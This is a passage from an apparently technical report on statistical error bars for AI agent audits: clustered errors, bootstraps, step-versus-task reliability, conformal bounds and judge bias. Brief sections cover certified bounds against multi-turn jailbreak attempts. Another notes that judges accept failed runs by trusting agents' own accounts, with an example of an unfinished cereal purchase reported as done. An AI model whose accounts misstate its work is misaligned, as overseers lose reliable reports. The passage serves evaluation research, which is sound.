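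Miller found larger differences on existing benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its clustered standard error was 1.34 points, 3.05 times the 0.44 given by the ordinary formula. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which contains the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage than DROP. To compare two agents on the same questions, Miller applies the clustered formula to the difference between their scores on each question.

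### Resampling whole conversations

The cluster bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation, and works for statistics that have no simple formula, such as a median or a correlation. For $k$ conversations, it has four steps:

1. Draw $k$ conversations at random from the sample, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Pool all the turns of the drawn conversations, including a conversation's turns twice if it was drawn twice.
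3. Calculate the failure rate, or any other statistic, from this pool.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the 95% interval.

The auditor includes or excludes each conversation as a whole, which preserves any dependence among its turns. Drawing single turns instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

Several agent benchmarks compute error bars by resampling whole tasks rather than individual attempts. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, does this because attempts at the same task had an intraclass correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) does it because attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment. That paper also compares two runs of an unchanged agent on the same retail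 tasks, three days apart. The success rate was the same both times, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −7 to +7 percentage points.

The auditor has to resample at the level the claim is about. *BountyBench* (2025), a cybersecurity benchmark, resamples code repositories as well as individual security tasks, so its intervals describe success on other repositories of the same kind. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) resamples first scenarios and then runs, separately within each app, so its intervals apply to new scenarios in the same apps but not to new apps.

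If no conversation contains a failure, neither the bootstrap nor the clustered standard error gives a usable interval. Every bootstrap resample has a failure rate of zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The auditor then needs the exact binomial bound, with the conversation as the unit.

### How many findings survive in real conversations

In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) applied these corrections to 202 conversations between four German-speaking users and ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini or Claude. The conversations contain 11,639 turn pairs, each a user's message and the model's reply. A judge gave each pair three yes-or-no labels, including whether the reply was manipulative. Schessl also calculated 66 metrics for the turns, such as measures of wording and running totals, and tested 113 metric-label combinations for correlation.

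Many of these series change slowly. Averaged over the conversations, the lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between a series' values at neighbouring turns) ranged from −0.393 for a metric that measures the change in another quantity to 0.922 for a running total. Each value of a running total includes everything added before it, so a hundred consecutive values contain far less information than a hundred independent measurements.

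Schessl first pooled all the turns as if they were independent and found 65 of the 113 correlations significant after applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings when there are many tests. Only 35 of those 65 were also significant at the 5% level under both a formula that corrects for autocorrelation and a bootstrap of whole conversations. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg to the corrected results of all 113 tests left 30 significant.

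The autocorrelation formula by itself would have passed all 65. For two series with lag-1 autocorrelations $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$, it gives the effective sample size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - \rho_x\rho_y}{1 + \rho_x\rho_y}.$$

One running total, for example, had an autocorrelation of 0.922, and the manipulation label had 0.315. Their product is 0.29, so the 11,395 turns count as about 6,260 independent observations. With that many observations, the correlation of 0.186 between the two series is about 15 standard errors from zero, and about two is enough for significance. But when Schessl resampled whole conversations, the p-value was 0.059, which is not significant.

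The formula assumes that dependence fades quickly with distance. If neighbouring turns have a correlation of 0.3, turns two apart have 0.09 and turns ten apart have almost none. But conversations also differ in their overall level, and that difference does not fade with distance. A conversation with a lot of manipulation may have many manipulative replies at both its beginning and its end. Differences between conversations made up 40.3% of the variation in the manipulation label and 56% to 60% of the variation in two of the running totals. When Schessl subtracted each conversation's average from both series, the correlation fell from 0.186 to 0.024. Most of the correlation therefore came from differences between only 202 conversations, while the formula counted thousands of turns. The bootstrap accounts for these differences because it draws whole conversations. Schessl did not separate the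 causes of all 30 failures, but differences between conversations probably explain many of them.

Schessl also simulated data sets of the same size in which the metric and the label were unrelated, so a test at the 5% significance level should find a correlation in 5% of them.

| Method | Share of false findings across the simulated settings |
|---|---|
| Pooled turns, at least one series without autocorrelation | 4.7% to 5.7% |
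| Pooled turns, both series autocorrelated | up to 70.6% |
| Autocorrelation formula alone | up to 52.0% |
| Bootstrap of whole conversations alone | 4.7% to 6.3% |
| Formula and bootstrap together | 4.2% to 6.2% |

The 70.6% figure comes from series with much stronger autocorrelation than most of the real ones. When the label's autocorrelation was 0.35, close to that of the real manipulation label, pooling produced false findings in up to 20.1% of cases. The formula performed badly even though the simulated conversations did not differ in their underlying level. One reason is that autocorrelations estimated from short conversations were too low, which made the estimated effective sample size too large.

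The 30 of 65 findings (46%) that failed may include real but weak relationships, which a corrected test has less power to detect, so this share does not estimate how many findings were false. Schessl had set aside 36 conversations, and these provide some evidence that the correction helps. Among findings from the other conversations, 10 of the 35 that had passed the correction were significant again in the 36, compared with 2 of the 21 that had not. Both groups are small, and the tests are not independent because they share conversations and labels.

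The data also come from only four people, one of whom contributed 79.1% of the turn pairs. Without this user, only 13 of 40 pooled findings survived. Resampling conversations treats one user's conversations as independent, which they may not be. The 46% also depends on how the metrics are defined at the start of a conversation, when there are too few turns to calculate them. With another reasonable definition, it fell to 36%.

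On three public collections of conversations between people, the correction changed almost nothing. All 23 pooled findings survived on DailyDialog, all 11 on the television dialogues of MELD, and 18 of 19 on the telephone calls of Switchboard. These collections have 1,000 or more conversations each, and their labels, such as whether an utterance is a question, have autocorrelations near or below zero. The correction mattered more on AnnoMI, a collection of counselling dialogues. Schessl calculated 24 correlations from it and compared intervals from resampling single utterances with intervals from resampling whole recordings. The intervals from whole recordings were typically 1.7 times as wide, and in one case four times, and 17 of them excluded zero, compared with 22 from single utterances. An auditor therefore cannot tell in advance whether the correction will matter, but can find out with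 little effort by resampling whole conversations.

### Repeated runs of one task

When an agent attempts the same task several times, the task is the cluster. If the agent gives the same answer every time, the repeats add no information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, put 225 scenarios to each model 30 times at settings that made the answers nearly identical. Treating each model's 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

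Agents usually vary more than this. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests information retrieval. The table shows the intraclass correlation for two models with web search, and the number of independent runs that would be as informative as the full set of runs, calculated from the design effect.

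| Benchmark | Questions | Runs | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: effective runs | GPT-5: correlation | GPT-5: effective runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 53 | 3,392 | 0.561 | 93 | 0.774 | 68 |
| GAIA level 2 | 86 | 5,504 | 0.662 | 129 | 0.745 | 115 |
| GAIA level 3 | 26 | 1,664 | 0.304 | 83 | 0.629 | 41 |
| FRAMES | 50 | 3,200 | 0.735 | 68 | 0.496 | 99 |

Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a high correlation as a sign of a reliable agent, because it means that the agent gives consistent results on each question and that most of the variation comes from differences in difficulty. But when the correlation is high, each repeat adds less information and so narrows the error bar less. The correlation also depends on the questions, because the same agent has a higher correlation on a set with a wider range of difficulty.

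Extra runs cannot replace extra tasks. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of one task. With $k$ tasks and $T$ runs of each,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{kT}.$$

More runs per task reduce only the second term. On GAIA level 2, one run of GPT-4o on each question gives 86 effective runs, four runs give 115, and 64 runs give 129. The limit is 130. If the total number of runs, $kT$, is fixed, so is the second term, and the best plan is to use as many different tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that with $\sigma_b^2$ five times $\sigma_w^2$, 100 tasks with four runs each have a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

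Mustahsan and colleagues also give a standard formula for the interval that divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent. For GPT-4o on GAIA level 2, it would give 23.2% plus or minus 1.1 percentage points. They report plus or minus 7.4 points in their results, which agrees with a calculation from the 86 question averages.

Extra runs are more useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks. A hard task is usually hard for both agents, so much of the variance between tasks cancels when the auditor subtracts one score from the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in such comparisons, the noise from repeated runs was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On the mathematics test MATH500 it was about twice as large, so averaging over several runs lets the auditor detect much smaller differences.

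Repeated runs also matter when the claim concerns only the tasks in the test. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent five times in each of 432 configurations on four scientific tasks. In 42% of task-configuration combinations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. They conclude that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each.

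### Tasks from the same repository

Tasks can also be related to each other, for example if they come from the same software project. Ameur and colleagues simulated a ranking of eight equally good agents on a test with 40 independent repositories of ten tasks each. Treating all 400 tasks as independent produced at least one false finding that one agent was better than another in 18.8% of the simulations. Clustering by repository reduced this to 3.5% and raised the share of simulations in which the reported ranges of ranks were correct for all eight agents from 81.3% to 96.5%.

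Many benchmarks have fewer than forty repositories. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which agents fix real software bugs, takes its 500 tasks from 12. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used the public results of 129 agents on these tasks to test how well intervals work with fewer repositories. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 tasks, calculated a nominal 95% interval by resampling whole repositories (a cluster bootstrap), and checked whether it contained the agent's success rate on all 500. The interval contained that rate 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository it never did, because every resample contained the same 40 tasks and the interval had no width. The ordinary interval for independent tasks contained the rate 83% of the time in that case, so a cluster bootstrap with very few clusters can be worse than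 no correction.

### Few clusters, unequal clusters and users

If there are only a few clusters, the best remedy is to collect more. If that is impossible, an auditor can take the intraclass correlation from earlier results. Qiu estimated it from ten other agents' results on SWE-bench Verified and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to 94% or 95%, even with one repository. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of math problems with many variants of each template, the same method raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. The method was less successful for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage of 76% for ten templates with ten variants each.

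This remedy assumes that the new agent resembles the earlier ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for most agents. With 20 tasks per repository, the interval would need to be 6% wider at the lower end of that range and 55% wider at the upper end. An auditor can use the upper end to be safe.

Other corrections use only the audit's own data. If the clusters are similar in size, the auditor can calculate one failure rate per cluster and use the t-distribution with $k - 1$ degrees of freedom for the interval. With five clusters, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96. The auditor can also use the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster but randomly changes the sign of each cluster's deviations from the average. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the known proof that this method works with a small, fixed number of clusters requires the clusters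 to be quite similar. If none of these assumptions is plausible, the auditor can limit the claim to the clusters in the sample.

Very unequal clusters cause much the same problem as few clusters. Schessl's four users contributed 79.1%, 10.1%, 6.3% and 4.4% of the turn pairs. If each user's turns all gave the same result, the average would be as uncertain as one from only 1.6 equally active users (one divided by the sum of the squared shares). An auditor can check how much a result depends on one cluster by recalculating it with each cluster left out, one at a time. Weighting every user equally limits the influence of the most active one but, as in the airline example, gives a different failure rate.

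When conversations are grouped by user, the auditor should resample users and keep each user's conversations together. This preserves the dependence between turns and between a user's conversations, so conversations need no separate correction. When Schessl resampled users instead of conversations, 26 of 67 pooled findings survived rather than 35, though with four users this is only a rough check. A further difficulty is that many conversations have no human ratings. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* studies an estimator that corrects for missing ratings and accounts for the correlation between one user's questions.

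Sometimes the records do not show which cases belong together, for example when a set of test prompts contains many versions of the same attack. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning and fit a statistical model in which prompts in the same group share part of their failure rate. On tests of resistance to attacks, this reduced the average error of the estimates by 4% to 73%. The result depends on whether prompts with similar meanings fail together, which an auditor can check by comparing failures within and between groups.

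## From the reliability of single steps to the reliability of a whole task

Corrections for clustering give a sound error bar for the share of an agent's steps that fail, but users mostly care whether the whole task succeeds. If steps are independent, the probability that they all succeed is the product of their individual success probabilities. For example, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would get all ten steps of a task right 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. If steps are not independent, agents with the same step success rate can differ widely in how often they complete the task.

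### Equal step rates with different task success

Lin and colleagues describe an agent that must complete two steps, both decided by a hidden fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, the agent completes the task half the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, it never completes the task. Each step succeeds half the time in both cases, so the product rule gives 1/4 for both, but the true values are 1/2 and 0.

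For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the missing information is the correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes:

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In the coin example, the second term is +1/4 when $\rho = 1$ and −1/4 when $\rho = -1$.

If each of ten steps succeeds in 95% of episodes, the task success rate can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if all ten steps fail in the same 5% of episodes, and 50% if each step fails in a different 5%, so that half of all episodes contain a failure. Multiplying the step rates, which assumes independence, gives 60%. If the steps are not independent, this estimate can overstate task success by up to 10 percentage points or understate it by up to 35. For twenty steps, the range is 0% to 95% and the product is 36%.

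### Is the product rule too optimistic?

When an early error makes later errors more likely, multiplying the steps' overall success rates underestimates how often an agent completes the whole task, rather than overestimating it as is often claimed. Suppose the first step succeeds 90% of the time, and the second succeeds 95% of the time after a success but only 30% after a failure. The second step's overall success rate is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 88.5%. The product of the overall rates is 0.9 × 0.885, or about 80%, but both steps succeed 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time. The product is too low because the 88.5% already includes the failures caused by first-step errors, and the product rule applies it to episodes where the first step succeeded.

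The same is true of longer tasks if each step is at least as likely to succeed when all earlier steps have succeeded as it is overall. Positive correlation between every pair of steps is not enough. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives two three-step processes in which each step fails half the time and any two steps fail together 27% of the time, a correlation of 0.08. The first process has two failures in 69% of episodes, three in 4% and none in 27%. The second has one failure in 69%, three in 27% and none in 4%. If the steps were independent, all three would succeed in 12.5% of episodes, which is less often than in the first process and more often than in the second. With three or more steps, an auditor therefore cannot calculate task success from step success rates and pairwise correlations alone.

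Correlation between failures helps an agent that has to get two steps right, but hurts a design in which a second agent is supposed to catch the first one's errors. In Li's example, two steps each fail 5% of the time with a correlation of about 0.3. Compared with independence, the chance that at least one fails drops from 9.8% to 8.3%, while the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.7%. The belief that correlated failures are dangerous comes partly from systems with a backup, which fail only if every part fails.

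When multiplying the steps' success rates greatly overestimates the reliability of the whole task, the more likely cause is that the step rates themselves are too high. Lin and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions, either in one shared conversation or separately, and asked for its confidence in each answer. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics) or TriviaQA (general knowledge), with 150 chains per condition.

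| Condition | Correct answers | Chains with all four correct | Correlation of errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, shared | 78.2% | 42.0% | 0.089 (0.023 to 0.159) |
| GSM8K, separate | 79.2% | 38.0% | 0.000 (−0.072 to 0.086) |
| TriviaQA, shared | 74.0% | 29.3% | 0.001 (−0.069 to 0.086) |
| TriviaQA, separate | 73.0% | 28.7% | 0.019 (−0.056 to 0.095) |

In the shared GSM8K condition, the product of the model's stated confidences averaged 84%, twice the true success rate of 42%. The product of its actual accuracies was 37.2%. Overconfidence added 46.8 points to the estimate, while dependence raised the true rate only 4.8 points above the product of accuracies. The evidence for that dependence is weak, because only one of four conditions showed it and the result was not corrected for multiple tests. But no answer fed into the next question, so these chains lacked the main source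 of dependence in real agents.

### Success rates after a clean history

There is an exact product rule that holds under any dependence. Let $q_t$ be the probability that step $t$ succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. The probability $R$ that all $T$ steps succeed is

$$R = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_T.$$

To estimate these conditional rates, the auditor needs complete episodes drawn from the kind of use the claim covers, with every step labeled. Testing each step separately from a prepared, correct starting state is a substitute only if the prepared states resemble those the agent would reach by itself.

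Few episodes reach the late steps without a failure, so there is little data for estimating the conditional success rates there. If an auditor records 200 episodes and every conditional success rate is 90%, only about 27 episodes reach step 20 without a failure. The standard error of the estimated rate grows from 2.1 percentage points at step 1 to 5.8 at step 20.

If all 200 episodes run to the end, the product of the estimated conditional rates equals the share of episodes without a failed step, which the auditor could have counted directly. The conditional rates still help the auditor find where tasks go wrong and use data from episodes that stopped early for unrelated reasons, such as a power cut.

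### Dependence between steps in a simulated household

Lin and colleagues also measured dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts, observes the result and acts again, for at most 50 steps. An expert planner calculates how many actions remain to the goal from any point, so every step has an exact label. Qwen3.5-9B completed 512 episodes and Llama-3.1-8B completed 416, with several attempts at each of 134 games.

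The table shows the correlation between a step's success and a clean history up to that step. It compares attempts at the same game, so differences in difficulty between games do not produce a correlation.

| A step counts as correct if | Qwen3.5-9B (95% interval) | Llama-3.1-8B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| It does not lengthen the remaining plan | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
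| The environment permits the action | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| It makes progress towards the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

Both models show clear dependence under the two stricter labels. The lenient label in the first row reveals little, since about 96% of Llama's steps pass it. An auditor who tries only one definition of a correct step could therefore miss the dependence.

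Even under the lenient label, the product rule gave estimates well below the true rates for Qwen. Among episodes that lasted at least 20 steps, the product of the overall step rates was 49.0%, but 62.2% of the episodes had a clean history. At 50 steps, the product was 13.9%, but 27.4% had a clean history. Differences in difficulty between games contribute to these gaps. They raised the correlation from 0.035 within games to 0.079 across all episodes. An auditor who wants the overall success rate has to include these differences.

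Lin and colleagues derive a limit on how wrong the product rule can be. Let $p_k$ be the overall success rate of step $k$, $h_k$ the probability of a clean history before it, and $c_k$ the correlation between success at step $k$ and a clean history. The success rate after a clean history is then

$$q_k = p_k + c_k\sqrt{\frac{(1-h_k)\,p_k\,(1-p_k)}{h_k}},$$

and the error of the product is at most the sum of the absolute differences between $q_k$ and $p_k$. These differences grow as clean histories become rare, because the square root contains the ratio $(1-h_k)/h_k$, which reaches 9 when only 10% are left. For Qwen at 20 steps, the limit was 23 percentage points and the actual error 13. At 50 steps it was 76 points, which would allow any true value from 0% to 90%. In a typical calculation with 20 steps at 90% each, the limit exceeds 100 points once the correlations reach about 0.13, and then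 it says nothing at all.

### Agents that retry and recover

The formulas so far give the probability that no step fails. This equals the probability of task success only if one failed step always ruins the task. That condition does not hold for an agent that can recover from an error by repeating a failed search or revising its plan.

In ALFWorld, agents often recovered from a wrong step but seldom went on to complete the task. Qwen made at least one wrong step, by the lenient label, in 201 episodes. The remaining plan later returned to its length before the error in 60% of these episodes, but Qwen completed the task in only 10% of the 201. For Llama, the figures were 63% and 8% of 258 episodes. Lin and colleagues attribute this gap to the steps the agents used to repair the damage. The published figures imply that Qwen also failed about 68 of the 311 episodes in which it made no wrong step.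 The label counts a step that neither helps nor harms as correct, so an agent can run out of steps without making an error.

Confidence scores for steps and for the task also erred in opposite directions. Over the last ten steps, Qwen's stated confidence in its individual actions was about 31 points too low, but its forecast of task success was 42 points too high. An auditor who checked only the step scores would have judged the agent underconfident.

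A different definition of step success can restore the product rule. If a step counts as a success whenever the task can still be completed afterwards, the task succeeds exactly when every step does, even for agents that recover. But the auditor can't observe this label directly and would have to estimate it, for example by restarting the agent many times from the same point. For claims about task success, labeling the outcome of each episode is usually easier.

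### Prediction sets at every step

A conformal guarantee for each step does not guarantee the same error rate for the whole task. A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers, calibrated to leave out the right one at most a stated share of the time. Suppose an agent produces such a set at each of ten steps, with a 5% error rate per step. The probability that at least one set misses the right answer, called the trajectory miscoverage, can be as high as 50%, because the misses at different steps may fall in different episodes.

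A union bound restores the guarantee. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so if each of ten steps has a miscoverage of at most 0.5%, the whole trajectory has a miscoverage of at most 5%. This holds however the steps depend on each other, but the maximum number of steps must be fixed in advance, and at each step the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable. Lowering the miscoverage allowed at each step makes the prediction sets larger and less useful, and it requires more calibration data. The smallest calibration set that gives a finite threshold grows from 19 cases per step at 5% miscoverage to 199 at 0.5%.

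If each step's coverage guarantee held after every error-free history, and not only on average, the auditor could multiply the coverage rates instead of using the union bound. Ordinary conformal calibration does not provide this stronger guarantee, and the gain would be tiny. Ten steps at 99.5% coverage give 95.1% by multiplication and 95% by the union bound.

Li tested the union bound on agents that detect network intrusions in two steps. A language model first classifies traffic into one of five categories, then identifies the type of attack from four candidates. With an error rate of 5% per step, the trajectory miscoverage should be at most 10%. It averaged 7.3% over 12 combinations of six models and two datasets. One combination reached 10.6%, which does not contradict the guarantee because the guarantee bounds the average over calibration sets.

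How loose the union bound was depended on the dataset. On one, misses at the two steps were almost uncorrelated and the trajectory miscoverage was between 8.7% and 10.6%, so a tighter bound would have gained little. On the other, the correlation averaged 0.58 and the trajectory miscoverage was 4.8%, which is 5.2 points below the 10% limit. About 3.2 of those points arose because the individual sets missed less often than allowed, and only 2.0 because the misses coincided.

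The correlation on this second dataset was the same when different models performed the two steps, and it disappeared when Li shuffled the cases. Some cases were evidently hard at both steps for any model. An earlier version of the test had produced an average correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.30 because the second label was the first one renamed. Auditors can create dependence this way whenever they derive one step's label from another's.

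An auditor can try to prove that the risk is lower than the union bound by counting the cases in which either step missed and calculating an exact binomial upper bound. With 397 test cases on one dataset and 109 on the other, the average bound was 12.4%, worse than the 10% already guaranteed. With 3,500 and 1,376 cases, it fell to 8.6%. Combining separate bounds for each step and for their overlap gave a looser bound of 9.9%. An auditor needs a large sample to observe rare overlaps. For example, if both steps miss together in 0.1% of cases, it takes about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such miss.

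Li shows that adding up the steps' miss rates and subtracting the overlaps of neighbouring steps gives a valid upper bound on the risk that at least one step misses. The same holds for any other set of pairs that links all the steps without a loop. With more than two steps, subtracting the overlap of every pair can give too low a figure. If three steps always miss together, with probability $p$, the true risk is $p$. Subtracting two overlaps gives $3p - 2p = p$, but subtracting all three gives $3p - 3p = 0$. If the auditor has the scores from all steps for the same cases, Li recommends calibrating one threshold on whole episodes instead, which avoids the problem.

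### Bounds for conversations under attack

Safety researchers have proposed similar bounds for conversations in which a user tries to provoke a harmful reply. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that all $k$ turns stay safe when an attacker may change up to five characters in each message of a given script.

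| Lower bound | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| $p^k$ | From every safe state, and for every permitted message, the next turn is safe with probability at least $p$. |
| $(1-\delta)^{k-m}\gamma^m$ | Conversation states fall into separate regions. A turn within a region is safe and stays there with probability at least $1-\delta$, and a turn that changes region is safe with probability at least $\gamma$. There are at most $m$ changes. |
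| $\beta^k$ | From every safe state, the next turn is safe and keeps a fixed share of the distance to unsafe states, with probability at least $\beta$. |
| $1-k(1-\beta)$ | The same as for $\beta^k$. This is a union bound. |

With $p$ = 95%, the simplest bound gives 60% for ten turns, the same number as the product rule at the start of this section. This 60% is a guaranteed minimum even if the turns are not independent, because $p$ is the worst case after any safe history rather than an average. But the bound falls quickly, to 36% after 20 turns and 8% after 50.

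The region bound helps if risky turns are rare. For 20 turns with three changes of region, $1-\delta$ = 98% and $\gamma$ = 70%, it gives 24%. Liu and colleagues compare this with 12% from the simplest bound at $p$ = 90%. But $p$ cannot be 90% if some permitted turns are safe only 70% of the time. With $p$ = 70%, the simplest bound is below 0.1%, so the region bound's advantage is larger than they state. That advantage depends entirely on the limit of three changes, because an attacker who can force a change at every turn reduces the region bound to $\gamma^{20}$, which is also below 0.1%.

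The claimed advantage of $\beta^k$ over $p^k$ does not follow from the definitions. Any turn that stays safe and keeps its distance from unsafe states is also a safe turn, so the worst-case $\beta$ cannot exceed the worst-case $p$. Yet for LLaMA-2-7B, the paper reports estimates of 0.79 for $\beta$ and 0.78 for $p$. The estimate of $\beta$ is based on the average over about 100 sampled turns per region, which can easily be higher than the worst case.

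The paper's main results come from a bound that combines regions with $\beta$. For GPT-4o, this bound is 55% for five turns and 32% for ten, compared with 44% and 20% from $p^k$. These gains are doubtful too. The combined bound equals the region bound multiplied by $\beta^m$, so it cannot be larger than the region bound, but for LLaMA-2-7B the paper reports 36% for the combined bound and 34% for the region bound.

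Liu and colleagues also ran 100 gradually escalating attacks per setting, and GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of the five-turn conversations. They take such results as confirmation that the bounds hold, but a safety rate measured against one scripted attack cannot confirm a claim about the worst attack. The formal guarantee also covers only small changes in spelling, not requests that escalate in meaning.

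## Labels from automated judges whose errors depend on the trajectory

The intervals in the earlier sections treat every label as correct. Expert review of long trajectories is slow and expensive, so auditors often use a judge, a language model that labels each trajectory a success or a failure. A judge makes mistakes, and labeling more episodes does not remove them.

### Correcting a judged success rate

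Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of successful episodes that it labels as successes, and its specificity $t$ is the share of failed episodes that it labels as failures. If an agent's true success rate is $\theta$, the judge labels a share

$$q = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-t)$$

of its episodes as successes. Solving for $\theta$ gives the usual correction, which comes from medical screening:

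$$\hat\theta = \frac{q + t - 1}{s + t - 1}.$$

For example, if $s$ and $t$ are both 0.9 and the judge labels 58% of episodes as successes, the corrected rate is 0.48/0.8, or 60%. The denominator, $J = s + t - 1$, is the Youden index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random, and dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by $1/J$.

The auditor estimates $s$ and $t$ from a calibration set that people have also labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty of these estimates. With $n$ judged episodes and a calibration set of $m_1$ successes and $m_0$ failures, the variance is approximately

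$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\, t(1-t)}{m_0}\right].$$

Suppose $s$ and $t$ are 0.9, the true rate is 50%, the calibration set has 100 successes and 100 failures, and $n$ is very large. The standard error is then 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if people had labeled 200 of the agent's own episodes instead. This advantage disappears if the judge is less accurate. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

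The correction still works if the new agent succeeds more or less often than the agents in the calibration set, but it assumes that $s$ and $t$ are the same for both. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and justify it on the grounds that the judge and prompt stay the same. The assumption is doubtful for agents because a success may take three clicks or eighty steps, and a judge may recognise one more easily than the other.

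### The bias when error rates do not carry over

Ameur and colleagues derive how far off the correction is. Let $s_0$, $t_0$ and $J_0$ be the values from the calibration set, and $s_a$ and $t_a$ the judge's average sensitivity and specificity on the trajectories of agent $a$. With enough data, the corrected rate approaches $\theta_a + B_a$, where

$$B_a = \frac{1}{J_0}\Big[(1-\theta_a)(t_0 - t_a) - \theta_a(s_0 - s_a)\Big].$$

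Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 on the calibration set. The new agent succeeds in half of its episodes but produces longer trajectories, on which the judge's sensitivity drops to 0.6 while its specificity stays at 0.9. The judge then labels 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35% of the episodes as successes. The correction changes this to (0.35 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 31%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure.

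Such a bias can also reverse a ranking. A weaker agent with a true success rate of 40%, whose trajectories resemble the calibration set, would get an estimate of 40% and rank above the better agent. If specificity on the longer trajectories also fell to 0.6, the two kinds of error would cancel and the corrected rate would be exactly 50%, but this happens only for an agent that succeeds half the time. A correct estimate for one agent is therefore weak evidence that the calibration suits another.

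### Judge errors on real trajectories

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from four web agents, each labeled by experts. Ameur and colleagues cite the following sensitivities for three judges on these data.

| Judge | Shortest third of trajectories | Long or capped third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

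When the correction used error rates from the other agents, its bias for the left-out agent ranged from −18.6 to +9.7 percentage points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the earlier analysis that produced these figures, and they do not claim that length causes the drop.

The original paper breaks sensitivity down by benchmark instead of length, and its figures are compatible with such a drop. A GPT-4o judge correctly labeled 94.6% of successes on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, but only 55.8% on WorkArena++, where each task combines several subtasks. The sensitivity of one version of the AER judge fell from 81.1% to 42.3%. However, the published success rates imply only 37 successful trajectories on WorkArena and 52 on WorkArena++, and the tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. The expert labels are also imperfect, since two annotators agreed on 89.3% of the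 trajectories they both labeled.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for judges, provides independent evidence of a length effect. Judges' accuracy was fairly stable on trajectories below 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. When length was measured in turns, however, accuracy was highest on medium-length trajectories and lower on both the shortest and the longest.

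Judges also mark failed runs as successful, often because they rely on the agent's own account. In one example from Lù and colleagues, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

Stronger agents may produce more convincing failures. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three automated judges assess code changes by 35 agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then compared their verdicts with software test results. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed changes, depending on the agent. Among failures on the same tasks, the three judges accepted those from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. A judge calibrated on a weak agent would therefore tend to overestimate a stronger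 agent's success rate.

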